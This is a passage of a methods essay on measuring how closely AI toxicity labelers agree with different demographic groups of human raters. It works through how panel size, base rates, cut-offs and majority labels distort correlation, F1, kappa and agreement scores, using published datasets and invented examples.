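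The calculation also uses 1.6 as the number of Black raters for each of the 1,003 comments. If raters were assigned at random, more than half of those comments had only one Black rater, and these single ratings lower reliability by more than the larger panels raise it. Allowing for this lowers the expected correlation from 0.50 to about 0.47. The observed correlation is 0.42, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.47, so the remaining difference is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

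An assumed $\rho$ of 0.3 is realistic. Pei and Jurgens report a Krippendorff's α of 0.29 for these ratings, after 0.35 in a pilot with eight people. Krippendorff's α compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance, and it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If the calculation treats the ratings as numbers, α is nearly equal to $\rho$. But the reported α covers all raters together, and $\rho$ within one group could be higher or lower.

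The spread of the group means offers a rough check. Means from smaller panels are noisier, so they should vary more from comment to comment. The formula predicts the following values if $\rho$ is 0.29 for everyone and the mean of all raters has a standard deviation of 0.76. The observed values are from Sun and colleagues.

| Group | Predicted standard deviation | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.79 | 0.79 |
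| Men | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Women | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Asian | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.06 | 1.27 |

Sun and colleagues note the larger spread for Black and Asian raters without mentioning panel size. Panel size explains nearly all of it for Asian raters and a good part of it for Black raters. The rest of the spread for Black raters arises either because they see larger differences between comments or because they disagree more with each other. The standard deviation can't distinguish these two causes, which have opposite effects on $\rho$.

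### Men and women compared with everyone

The formula also explains why models in the 2023 preprint correlated less with ratings from men alone or women alone than with ratings from everyone together. Sun and colleagues concluded that men and women rate differently and that pooling balances this out.

Alipour and colleagues' data show the same pattern. GPT-4o mini's correlation is 0.67 with all raters, but 0.58 with men and 0.61 with women. If $\rho$ is 0.3, going from eight raters per comment to four would lower the correlation from 0.67 to 0.60 for men and 0.61 for women. Splitting the raters into two random halves would have produced nearly the same drop. Since Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men's and women's ratings, the number of raters explains the drop better than gender does.

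### Predicted and observed gaps for other models

The same calculation turns any model's correlation with White raters into expected correlations with Asian and Black raters. Alipour and colleagues published six models' correlations with group means. The last row is for the original Ruddit scores, which Pei and Jurgens correlated with their own raters' means.

| Labeler | White, observed | Asian, expected | Asian, observed | Black, expected | Black, observed |
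|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Solar | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Ruddit scores | 0.66 | 0.46 | about 0.4 | 0.49 | about 0.4 |

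For Asian raters, panel size is enough to account for nearly the whole gap in most rows. For Black raters, a gap of 0.04 to 0.09 remains for every model after accounting for panel size. The six results aren't independent because they all use the same 32 or so Black raters, so if that group were unusual, it would affect every row.

Most of the gap in the Ruddit row would be there whoever the annotators were. The Ruddit scores came from people, and Pei and Jurgens inferred from the gap that most of the original annotators were probably White. That may be true, but most of the gap is not evidence for it.

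### Why majority labels narrow the gap

When GPT-4o mini is compared with the majority label in each group instead of the mean, its correlation with White raters falls from 0.67 to 0.56, while its correlation with Black raters hardly changes. If a comment has only one Black rater, the mean and the majority label are the same, so the switch doesn't affect that comment.

But if a comment has six White raters who answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the majority label is 1, the most common answer, and the mean is 2.67. The majority label discards four of the six ratings, so it loses much of the benefit of the larger panel. Changing one of the two 1s could also change the majority label completely, while the mean, which uses all six ratings, would move only a little.

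The comparison using the majority label is still unfair, because White raters' labels remain more stable than Black raters' labels. The metric has become worse at measuring agreement with White raters and no better at measuring agreement with Black raters.

### Absolute error against group means

The metric that Sun and colleagues used in 2025 also depends on panel size. If a model's rating exactly matched the average an unlimited panel would give, its error would be zero against a very large panel, but against a single rater it would be as large as that rater's difference from the group average.

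Suppose the model's misses have a standard deviation of 0.7 points around zero and individual raters vary as much as in the check above. The average error would then be about 0.65 against the White means and 0.86 against the Black means, a gap of 0.22 even though the model is equally aligned with both groups. The published gap for GPT-4 is also 0.22. The match is partly luck, since a standard deviation of 1 would give a gap of 0.17, but panel size could clearly produce most of this result. The regression compares groups on the same comments, but that doesn't remove the problem.

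The results for the other models were mixed. Six of the nine were significantly closer to White raters than to Black raters, Mistral and Qwen showed no significant difference, and Tulu2-7B was significantly closer to Black raters, by 0.07 points. Sun and colleagues' statement that all the models were closer to White raters is therefore too strong.

One possible reason is that some of these models rated far too harshly. If a model answers 4 and a group's true mean is 2, noise in the panel's average is as likely to reduce the error as to increase it. Panel size then matters little, and Black raters' higher scores bring them closer to the model.

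### Distances to individual raters

Schäfer and colleagues compared the model with one person at a time, so every group has a panel size of one. GPT-4o's ratings were still 0.22 points further from Black raters' than from White raters', and Claude's were 0.19 points further. The regression also accounts for differences between individual raters, so this is the best evidence in POPQUORN that the gap isn't entirely an effect of panel size. For Asian raters, the differences were only 0.09 and 0.03 points and not significant, as we'd expect if panel size explains their lower correlations.

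Brown and colleagues counted exact matches, which also don't depend on the number of raters. But they combined Black, Asian and all other non-White raters into one group of 65 people, so their comparison can't show whether Black and Asian raters differ in this way.

However, a model may be 0.2 points further from Black raters because they rate more severely, rather than because they have a different view of which comments are worse. Their scores were 0.29 points higher on the same comments, which alone is enough to produce that gap if the model mostly rates below the human raters.

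The labels in the prompt may have added to this. The human scale ended at "Very offensive", which counted as 5. The models chose between "not", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely offensive", so "very offensive" counted as 4. A model that chose the same words as a rater at the top of the scale would be a point too low, and this would most affect the group that gives more high ratings. Correlation is still useful because such shifts mostly don't affect it.

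Age mattered as well as race. The distance grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age, so a 65-year-old would be roughly 0.4 points further from the model than a 25-year-old. Schäfer and colleagues add that the recorded traits together explain little of the variation in distance.

### Equal-sized subsamples

The simplest remedy is to give both groups the same number of raters, as in the rerun suggested for the hate speech posts. For each of the 1,003 comments with a Black rater, a researcher would draw as many White raters as the comment has Black raters, then average the correlations over many draws. A 2026 study of 23 open-weight models used matched rater counts as a check.

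This method needs no assumption about $\rho$, but it drops a third of the comments and about three quarters of the White ratings on the remaining comments. Matching all three racial groups at once would probably leave fewer than 500 comments.

In the illustration, the correlation for White raters would fall to about 0.50, compared with 0.42 for Black raters. With a thousand comments, the 95% interval for that difference would be roughly ±0.07, so a gap of 0.08 would be barely detectable. The true uncertainty is larger because all the Black raters' ratings come from so few people.

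Equal numbers of raters also don't guarantee equally reliable averages. If Black raters disagree more with each other, their average rating will correlate less with the model's ratings, even when the groups are the same size. Whether that counts as worse alignment depends on whether the researcher cares about the group's average view or the views of its individual members.

### Correcting for unreliability

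The other statistical remedy keeps all the data and divides each observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_k}$. With $\rho$ at 0.3, this gives 0.78 for White raters and $0.42/0.64 \approx 0.66$ for Black raters. These values estimate the correlation the model would have with the average rating of an unlimited panel from each group.

The main drawback is that the result depends heavily on $\rho$, which may differ between groups. If $\rho$ were 0.2 for Black raters and 0.3 for White raters, the corrected correlation for Black raters would be 0.79, and the gap would disappear. If $\rho$ were instead 0.4 for Black raters, their corrected correlation would be 0.58, and the gap would be 0.20.

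A researcher can estimate $\rho$ for Black raters only from comments that at least two of them rated, and there are probably fewer than 450 such comments. The final interval has to include the uncertainty in that estimate. One way to do this is to recompute $\rho$ in every bootstrap sample, resampling whole raters instead of single ratings. With noisy data, a corrected correlation can exceed 1.

Collecting more ratings would avoid most of these problems. Getting 6.4 ratings per comment from Black raters would take about 8,000 more ratings, or 160 more people rating 50 comments each. Pei and Jurgens paid \$12 an hour, and the median rater took 13 minutes, so the wages would be about \$420 before Prolific's fees. Recruiting them would also increase the number of Black raters from about 32 to about 190, which neither subsampling nor the correction can do.

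## Toxicity labels from targeted and untargeted raters: F1, accuracy and kappa

Correlation and absolute error suit ratings on a scale, but a moderation tool usually has to give a yes-or-no answer. Researchers score such answers with accuracy, F1 or kappa, all of which can change with how often a group calls posts toxic. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test case because it divides raters by whether they belong to the group a post is about.

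### The posts and the two sides

ModelCitizens has 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. Of these, 2,520 come from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. The other 4,302 repeat those statements within a short hostile or harmless Reddit-style conversation written by GPT-4o.

The raters were 828 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. They rated how toxic, offensive or harmful each post was to the targeted group, from 1 to 5. Each post has six ratings, three from members of that group (the ingroup) and three from other people (the outgroup), for a total of about 40,000 ratings. Suvarna and colleagues counted a score above 3 as toxic because this cut-off gave the highest agreement between raters.

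The paper doesn't specify how three ratings become one score. As with the hate speech posts, the mean and the majority can give different labels. Ratings of 3, 3 and 5 have a mean of 3.67, which counts as toxic, but the majority label is non-toxic because two of the three ratings are below the cut-off.

### How often the two sides disagreed

The ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of posts, and the outgroup called posts toxic more often. Suvarna and colleagues call it "amplified harm" when only the outgroup labels a post toxic, and "missed harm" when only the ingroup does. Amplified harm was more common than missed harm for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people, but less common for posts about Asian people.

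With only three raters on each side, many of these differences would occur by chance. Suppose that 40% of ratings are toxic, each side uses its majority label, the chance of a toxic rating follows a beta distribution across posts, and raters agree as much as the published Krippendorff's α values suggest (0.30 to 0.47, depending on the targeted group). Two random panels of three from the same population would then disagree on roughly 18% to 26% of posts. This estimate is rough, partly because α covers both sides together, but it means the 27.5% figure is weak evidence that the two sides hold different views. The direction of the differences is better evidence, since chance alone would produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm.

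The rate of disagreement also depends on the posts. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found high disagreement about toxicity between African American raters and a control pool on 12.4% of comments, and between LGBTQ raters and a control pool on 12.5%. For threats, the figures were 0.5% and 0.4%.

### Scores for yes-or-no labels

Every score in this section is calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are posts that both the model and the group label toxic, and true negatives (TN) are posts that neither labels toxic. False positives (FP) are posts that only the model labels toxic, and false negatives (FN) are posts that only the group labels toxic. "False" means only that the model's label differs from the group's.

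Precision is the share of the model's toxic labels that the group agrees with, and recall is the share of the group's toxic posts that the model catches. F1 combines the two:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\quad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\quad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 leaves out true negatives, so posts that both the model and the annotator group label "not toxic" don't count toward the score. Macro F1 includes them by averaging the F1 for "toxic" and the F1 for "not toxic". Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model and the group label the same way.

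Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for the agreement expected by chance. If the model calls a share $m$ of posts toxic and the group calls a share $g$ toxic, then

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e = mg+(1-m)(1-g).$$

Here $p_e$ is how often two labelers with those rates would agree if their labels were unrelated. Kappa is 0 when agreement equals $p_e$ and 1 when agreement is perfect.

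### Same error rates, different scores

Suppose that a model catches 80% of the posts that each group calls toxic and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Group A calls half of its posts toxic, and group B calls a fifth of its posts toxic. For 100 posts per group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 |
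| True negatives | 40 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "toxic" | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| F1 for "not toxic" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.49 |

F1 for "toxic" is nearly 0.2 lower for group B, even though the model makes each kind of error at the same rate for both groups. Group B labels fewer posts toxic, so the model has fewer toxic posts to catch and more non-toxic posts to wrongly flag. An F1 gap can therefore reflect how often each group uses the label. F1 for "not toxic" is higher for group B, so the group with the higher F1 depends on which label the researcher treats as the positive class.

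Accuracy is the same for both groups here only because the model correctly labels 80% of toxic posts and 80% of non-toxic posts. If it caught 90% of toxic posts but wrongly flagged 40% of the others, its accuracy would be 0.75 for group A and 0.66 for group B.

Real groups often differ much less in how often they use the label than the groups in this example. In the regression in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters from racial minorities had 1.13 times the odds of other raters of calling a random comment toxic. If other raters called 20% of comments toxic, minority raters would call about 22% toxic. With the error rates in the table, this would raise F1 from 0.62 to 0.64. Nonbinary raters had 0.71 times the odds of men, which would lower F1 from 0.62 to about 0.55.

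### When both groups rate the same posts

Groups A and B in the example can't have rated the same posts, because the model flags 50 of group A's posts and 32 of group B's. On a shared set of posts, the model flags the same number whichever group it's compared with. If the groups label different shares of those posts toxic, the model's error rates must differ between the groups.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an identity that helps here. It splits disagreement into a part that comes from unequal rates and a remainder:

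$$\underbrace{FP+FN}_{\text{all disagreement}} = \underbrace{|FP-FN|}_{\text{how many}} + \underbrace{2\min(FP,FN)}_{\text{which ones}},$$

with each count as a share of all posts. Since $FP-FN$ equals $m-g$, the first part is the smallest disagreement possible when the model and the group use the label at different rates. If a model flags 50% of posts and a group calls 20% toxic, accuracy can't exceed 70%, even if the model flags every post that the group calls toxic. In the depression study, unequal rates accounted for most of the disagreement at a screening score of 10.

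Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, make a similar distinction when they compare groups of human raters. "Prevalence" is the share of labels that differ, and "intensity" runs from −1 to 1 depending on which group labels more severely. For yes-or-no labels, prevalence multiplied by the absolute value of intensity is the "how many" part.

### Moderation tools and language models on ModelCitizens

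Suvarna and colleagues tested ten existing systems, all from 2025 or earlier, on 669 posts and scored them only against the ingroup's labels. They also trained two models, including LlamaCitizen.

The paper's accuracy and F1 scores determine the share of true positives, which is $F_1e/(2-2F_1)$, where $e$ is the error rate. The last three columns below are estimates that assume the ingroup called 40% of the test posts toxic, as in the full dataset. The published scores are possible only if the ingroup called between about 37% and 45% of the test posts toxic.

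| Labeler | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | Posts flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 0.21 | 13% | 12% | 0.02 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 0.32 | 22% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 0.56 | 50% | 32% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 0.69 | 89% | 63% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 0.70 | 88% | 61% | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 0.71 | 94% | 65% | 0.43 |
| LlamaCitizen | 75.2% | 0.72 | 79% | 48% | 0.50 |
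| Never flags | 60.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always flags | 40.0% | 0.57 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Llama Guard, a model built for moderation, is more accurate than GPT-4o by only about five posts, and its F1 is much lower. The two models disagree with the ingroup about equally often, but in different ways. Of GPT-4o's 32 points of disagreement, about 23 come from flagging too many posts. Only about 8 of Llama Guard's 31 points come from flagging posts at a different rate than the ingroup, and the rest come from flagging different posts.

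F1 is a poor measure for systems that flag few posts. Llama Guard has a slightly lower F1 than a program that flags everything, although its kappa is clearly higher. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since a program that flags nothing has higher accuracy than Perspective. Perspective's result also depends on the cut-off score of 0.7 that Suvarna and colleagues used to count a post as toxic.

### The missing outgroup scores

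Suvarna and colleagues treat low accuracy against ingroup labels as a sign that models are misaligned with targeted groups. But measuring an alignment gap also requires scores against outgroup labels, since a model could have 68% accuracy against both sets of labels.

The published figures leave a very wide range. A model has the same label as both sides, or neither, on posts where the sides agree. On the remaining 27.5%, it matches exactly one side. If it matches the ingroup on a share $c$ of those posts, then

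$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{out}}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{in}}+0.275\,(1-2c).$$

GPT-4o's accuracy against the outgroup could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. It may well be higher than its accuracy against the ingroup, because GPT-4o flags many posts and the outgroup calls more posts toxic than the ingroup does. Suvarna and colleagues have both sets of labels, so they could calculate this accuracy without collecting more ratings.

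Their training experiment comes closest to comparing the two sides. They trained copies of the same Llama model on different labels and tested each against the ingroup's labels. Accuracy was 64.3% without training, 72.3% after training on outgroup labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both sides, and 75.2% with ingroup labels. Training on outgroup labels gave most of the improvement that ingroup labels gave, and ingroup labels beat the combined vote by only about two posts.

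### Accuracy for each targeted group

GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.8% on posts about women and 61.1% on posts about Asian people, and most models did best on posts about women. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that the models are well aligned with women, but each group rated different posts. Raters also agreed with each other most on posts about women (α = 0.47, compared with 0.32 for posts about Asian people), and more consistent human labels are easier to match.

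The share of toxic posts matters too. It was 33.3% for posts about Jewish people and 48.1% for posts about Black people. GPT-4o seems to be much better at catching toxic posts than at clearing harmless ones, so it should do better where more posts are toxic. Llama Guard should do worse there. If their estimated error rates were the same for every group, their accuracy would be:

| Labeler | Jewish, expected | Jewish, observed | Black, expected | Black, observed |
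|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 64.3% | 71% | 66.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71% | 67.8% | 66% | 63.4% |

The differences go in the expected directions, so the two models may rank these groups differently just because one flags more posts than the other. But with only about 80 test posts per group, the 95% interval for each accuracy is roughly ±10 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

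### Moving the cut-off

Turning a 1-to-5 rating into a yes-or-no label can also change which group a model appears to agree with. Suppose that one rater from each group rates the same ten posts, and the model calls the first five toxic:

| Posts | Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Toxic | 5 | 4 |
| 3–5 | Toxic | 4 | 3 |
| 6–8 | Not toxic | 3 | 2 |
| 9–10 | Not toxic | 1 | 1 |

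The ModelCitizens rule counts only ratings above 3 as toxic. Under this rule, group A labels posts 1 to 5 toxic and matches the model on all ten posts, while group B labels only posts 1 and 2 toxic. If a rating of 3 also counts as toxic, group B matches the model on all ten posts, and group A labels posts 1 to 8 toxic.

| Ratings counted as toxic | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | F1, A | F1, B | Kappa, A | Kappa, B |
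|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Changing the cut-off changes which group the AI labeler agrees with more on all three scores, even though the ratings stay the same and both groups rank the posts in the same order. Switching from F1 to kappa doesn't prevent this, because the cut-off changes the reference labels. Researchers should therefore report results at more than one cut-off.

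The same score may also mean different things in different groups. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) tested how well ratings of images and their prompts tracked a yes-or-no safety judgment. For East Asian raters, precision didn't rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3, so a cut-off within that range would not reliably separate safer items from less safe ones.

Removing a middle option can also hide disagreement. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) dropped the "unclear" answers from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset to get a yes-or-no task. Median disagreement fell to 7.7% of its original level. If groups differ mainly in how they handle borderline posts, a study of the remaining labels could miss most of the difference.

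Cai and Zafarani also tested models on the POPQUORN comments, counting ratings of 1 and 2 as non-offensive. When they added raters' demographic details to Mistral 7B's prompt, its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 75.4%, but its F1 fell from 0.44 to 0.43. The F1 scores appear to be macro-averaged, judging by the precision and recall figures. A model that always gave the more common answer would have almost the same accuracy and macro F1 as Mistral with the added details, so the accuracy gain probably came from Mistral giving that answer nearly every time rather than from matching individual raters better.

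### Per-group F1 in PERSEVAL

PERSEVAL, the evaluation framework by Lo and colleagues, computes F1 in several ways from the same predictions. Global F1 pools all the individual ratings. User-level F1 is the average of the F1 for each rater, and text-level F1 is the average of the F1 for each text. On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, a RoBERTa model trained without rater information had a global F1 of 0.69, a user-level F1 of 0.64 and a text-level F1 of 0.52.

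The low text-level score may partly reflect texts that no rater called hateful. F1 can't be above zero on such a text, and it is undefined if the model also answers "not hateful" every time. Many programs record undefined values as zero, which would give the model the lowest possible score for correct answers.

Trait-level F1 is the most relevant score for comparing annotator groups. It scores the model against each group, then averages those scores within a trait such as gender. The published tables give only the averages, which don't show whether the model agreed more with men or with women, but the PERSEVAL software can output the score for each group.

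Lo and colleagues report one measure separately for each group, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's labels and the group's labels. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. For a set of tweets about Brexit, the targeted group was three Muslim immigrants in the UK and the control group was three researchers.

| Model and prompt | Targeted group | Control group |
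|---|---|---|
| Llama, group trait | 0.138 | 0.151 |
| Mixtral, group trait | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| Llama, trait and examples | 0.302 | 0.518 |
| Mixtral, trait and examples | 0.174 | 0.229 |

The models were closer to the targeted raters in all four set-ups, but the first two differences were small, and there were only three targeted and three untargeted raters. The results don't show which group the models match under default prompting, because the prompts told the model to answer as a member of the group and two set-ups added examples of the person's own labels. Unusable answers counted as an extra label, which could have increased some distances.

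### Different corrections for chance

*Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions of kappa on three hate speech datasets, one in Spanish and two in English. Three people had labelled each post, and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled it again. The study doesn't separate human raters by demographic group, but its results are relevant to anyone who uses kappa to compare groups.

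On HateXplain, one of the English datasets, the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.24. Fleiss' kappa, which covers all three models at once, was −0.03 for the same labels. Both values were 0.51 for the human raters.

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each labeler's own rate of "hate" labels, while Fleiss' kappa uses the pooled rate. For two labelers with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, pooling raises chance agreement by $(p_1-p_2)^2/2$, so Fleiss' kappa is lower than Cohen's when the rates differ. According to the study's error analysis, Nemo flagged far more posts than the other two models. The human raters presumably used the label at similar rates, which would explain why their two scores match.

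Piot and colleagues also used normalized cross-kappa, which divides the chance-corrected agreement between humans and models by the square root of the product of the agreement among the humans and the agreement among the models. This resembles the correction for unreliable ratings in POPQUORN. On HateXplain the result was 0.41, higher than any single model's Cohen's kappa with the human majority label (0.34 for Nemo, 0.03 for Llama and about 0.01 for DeepSeek).

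The higher figure is hard to interpret, because low agreement between the models makes the divisor smaller. That adjustment makes sense if the three models are noisy versions of the same labeler, but these models label very differently. The adjustment also depends on using Cohen's kappa for the agreement between models, because the Fleiss value is negative and has no real square root.

For Llama on HateXplain, Piot and colleagues report 2,794 missed hate posts and 691 false positives. If these counts cover all 20,109 posts, they imply a kappa of about 0.54, but the reported kappa is 0.03. Nemo's counts imply 0.29, fairly close to its reported 0.34. Either Llama's counts cover a different set of posts or one of its figures is wrong.

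In a second experiment, Piot and colleagues tested whether model labels could rank hate speech classifiers in the same order as human labels. They made artificial classifiers by randomly flipping different shares of the human majority labels, then calculated each one's F1 against both kinds of labels. Nemo's labels gave almost the same rankings as human labels, with rank correlations of about 0.95 or higher on all three datasets. DeepSeek's labels gave a rank correlation of −0.75 on Measuring Hate Speech, where its kappa with the human majority was slightly negative.

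This is an easy test for a model with above-chance agreement, because random flips make a classifier worse in the same way for every kind of post. Real classifiers can fail on particular kinds of posts, such as those with reclaimed slurs. If the AI labeler makes the same mistakes, it could rank such a classifier too high even if its labels pass this test.

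## Majority label or individual ratings: ranking AI judges of toxicity

Piot and colleagues scored their AI classifiers against the majority label of three raters. Agreement with the majority label counts one miss whether a model contradicts every rater or sides with four out of ten, even though contradicting every rater is a much stranger mistake. Agreement with individual ratings treats the two mistakes differently, but it also has a complication.

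### The ceiling on individual agreement

When raters disagree about a text, as they did about the texts that Brown and colleagues scored, a model's label cannot match every rater. If six of a group's ten members call a comment toxic, a single label can match at most 60% of the group.

The ceiling for a comment is the share of the group that chose the most common answer. If $p_i(x)$ is the share that gave comment $i$ the answer $x$, the ceiling over $n$ comments is

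$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i, \qquad q_i = \max_x p_i(x).$$

The ceiling depends only on the raters, so two groups can have different ceilings. The entropy adjustment by Brown and colleagues doesn't fully account for this difference, because it uses disagreement among all the raters of a text rather than within each group.

### A reversal with ten comments

Suppose two groups each rate ten comments as toxic or not toxic. Group A splits 6 to 4 on every comment, and group B splits 9 to 1. The model gives group A's majority answer on eight comments and group B's on seven.

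For group A, the model matches 60% of the members on eight comments and 40% on the other two, so individual agreement is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. For group B, it is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$.

| | Group A | Group B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority agreement | 80% | 70% | A |
| Individual agreement | 56% | 66% | B |
| Ceiling | 60% | 90% | |
| Individual agreement ÷ ceiling | 0.93 | 0.73 | A |

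The right figure depends on what we want to know. If a forum would otherwise have the group vote on each comment, majority agreement is how often the model would reach the same decision. Individual agreement is the chance that a random member would agree with the model's label on a random comment. The ratio in the last row is how close the model comes to the best possible result for that group from any labeler that gives one answer per comment.

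The ratio is easy to misread, though. A coin flip matches half of the individual ratings in either group, which gives it a ratio of 0.83 for group A and 0.56 for group B. The coin's ratio for group A is therefore higher than the model's ratio for group B. Even a model that missed every majority label in group A would have a ratio of 0.67 for that group.

The reason is that individual agreement has a floor as well as a ceiling. With $h_i = 1$ when the model matches the majority and 0 when it doesn't, individual agreement on yes-or-no labels is

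$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-q_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\,(2q_i-1).$$

The first term is the lowest possible score, which a model would get by always siding with the minority. The second term adds the group's margin for every majority the model matches. That margin is 0.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B, so individual agreement gives little weight to close votes.

Subtracting the floor and dividing by the gap between floor and ceiling gives 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B. These match the majority agreement figures because every comment within a group has the same margin. On real data, the result would be a majority agreement score that gives more weight to comments with clear majorities. This score seems better than the plain ratio for comparing groups, but it becomes unstable if a group splits almost evenly on nearly every comment.

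### Majority labels from small panels

The 80% and 70% in the example are based on the assumption that we know what the whole group thinks. If the groups are large and a researcher samples only a few members of each, the sample's majority will sometimes differ from the group's. With three raters, this happens on 35% of comments that split the group 6 to 4 and on 3% of comments that split it 9 to 1.

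| Raters per comment | Majority agreement, A | Majority agreement, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 66% |
| 3 | 59% | 69% |
| 9 | 64% | 70% |
| 23 | 70% | 70% |
| Whole group | 80% | 70% |

With three raters per comment, group B still leads by ten points, and group A needs about 23 raters per comment to catch up. When panels are as small as those in ModelCitizens, or those of Black raters in POPQUORN, a majority label gives results much closer to individual agreement than its name suggests.

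A small sample also makes the ceiling look too high. Three raters can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so group A's apparent ceiling would average 76%, although its true ceiling is 60%. The ratios would then be about 0.74 and 0.73, and group A's large lead would nearly disappear.

### Close votes and clear votes

Researchers face a similar problem when they choose between models. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) study automatic evaluation, including general-purpose language models used as "judges" to rate the output of other AI systems. They argue that one overall correlation between human and machine labels can hide important discrepancies in the machine labels, and they divide the data by how uncertain the human labels are.

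An invented example with majority labels shows why that division helps. Two judges label 100 comments. The human raters split 9 to 1 on half of the comments and 6 to 4 on the other half.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majorities matched, 9–1 comments | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Majorities matched, 6–4 comments | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Majority agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Individual agreement | 67% | 61% |

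Judge X matches the majority on 90% of the clear comments and 60% of the close ones, as often as a typical rater would. Judge Y matches the majority more often than a typical rater on the close comments, but it contradicts nine out of ten raters on 15 of the clear ones. Both judges have the same majority agreement because Y's extra matches on close comments cancel out its extra mistakes on clear ones.

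If most votes in a dataset are close, majority agreement mainly measures how well a judge predicts narrow majorities. Different raters could have reversed some of those majorities, so a small lead is weak evidence that one judge is better. Separate results for comments with clear votes and comments with close votes would at least show what kind of mistakes a judge makes.

### Raters who would accept either answer

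So far, we have assumed that each rater has one definite opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a single rater may find more than one answer reasonable, for example because the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely or the comment lacks context. They call this rating indeterminacy, which is different from disagreement between raters.

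Most datasets use forced choice, which means the rater must pick one answer. The alternative is to let raters mark every answer that could reasonably apply. The answers a rater marks are called a response set.

Some example figures from the paper fit a single comment. Suppose that 20% of raters would accept only "toxic", 50% would accept only "not toxic" and 30% would accept either. If the last group chooses evenly when forced, 35% of raters answer "toxic" and 65% answer "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues consider four ways to combine such ratings:

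| Combination | Result for this comment |
|---|---|
| Hard | "Not toxic" |
| Soft | 35% "toxic", 65% "not toxic" |
| Hard response set, 50% cut-off | Both answers acceptable |
| Soft response set | 50% accept "toxic", 80% accept "not toxic" |

The hard label is the majority label, and the soft label is the distribution of ratings. Neither shows how many raters would have accepted both answers. A forced choice that splits 35% "toxic" and 65% "not toxic" would look the same whether every rater would accept only the answer they chose or some would accept either.

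Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets from forced-choice ratings only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The "not sure" option in the Lab in the Wild experiment differs slightly because a volunteer could also choose it after failing to understand the post.

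The highest possible agreement with individual raters also depends on how the researcher asks the question. When raters must choose one label for this comment, the best label matches 65% of their answers, but 80% of raters would accept it.

### Hit rate, divergence and squared error

The paper pairs each way of combining ratings with different metrics. Hit rate is the share of items on which the judge's most common answer matches the humans', so it's another name for majority agreement. The paper also tests Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's α on hard labels.

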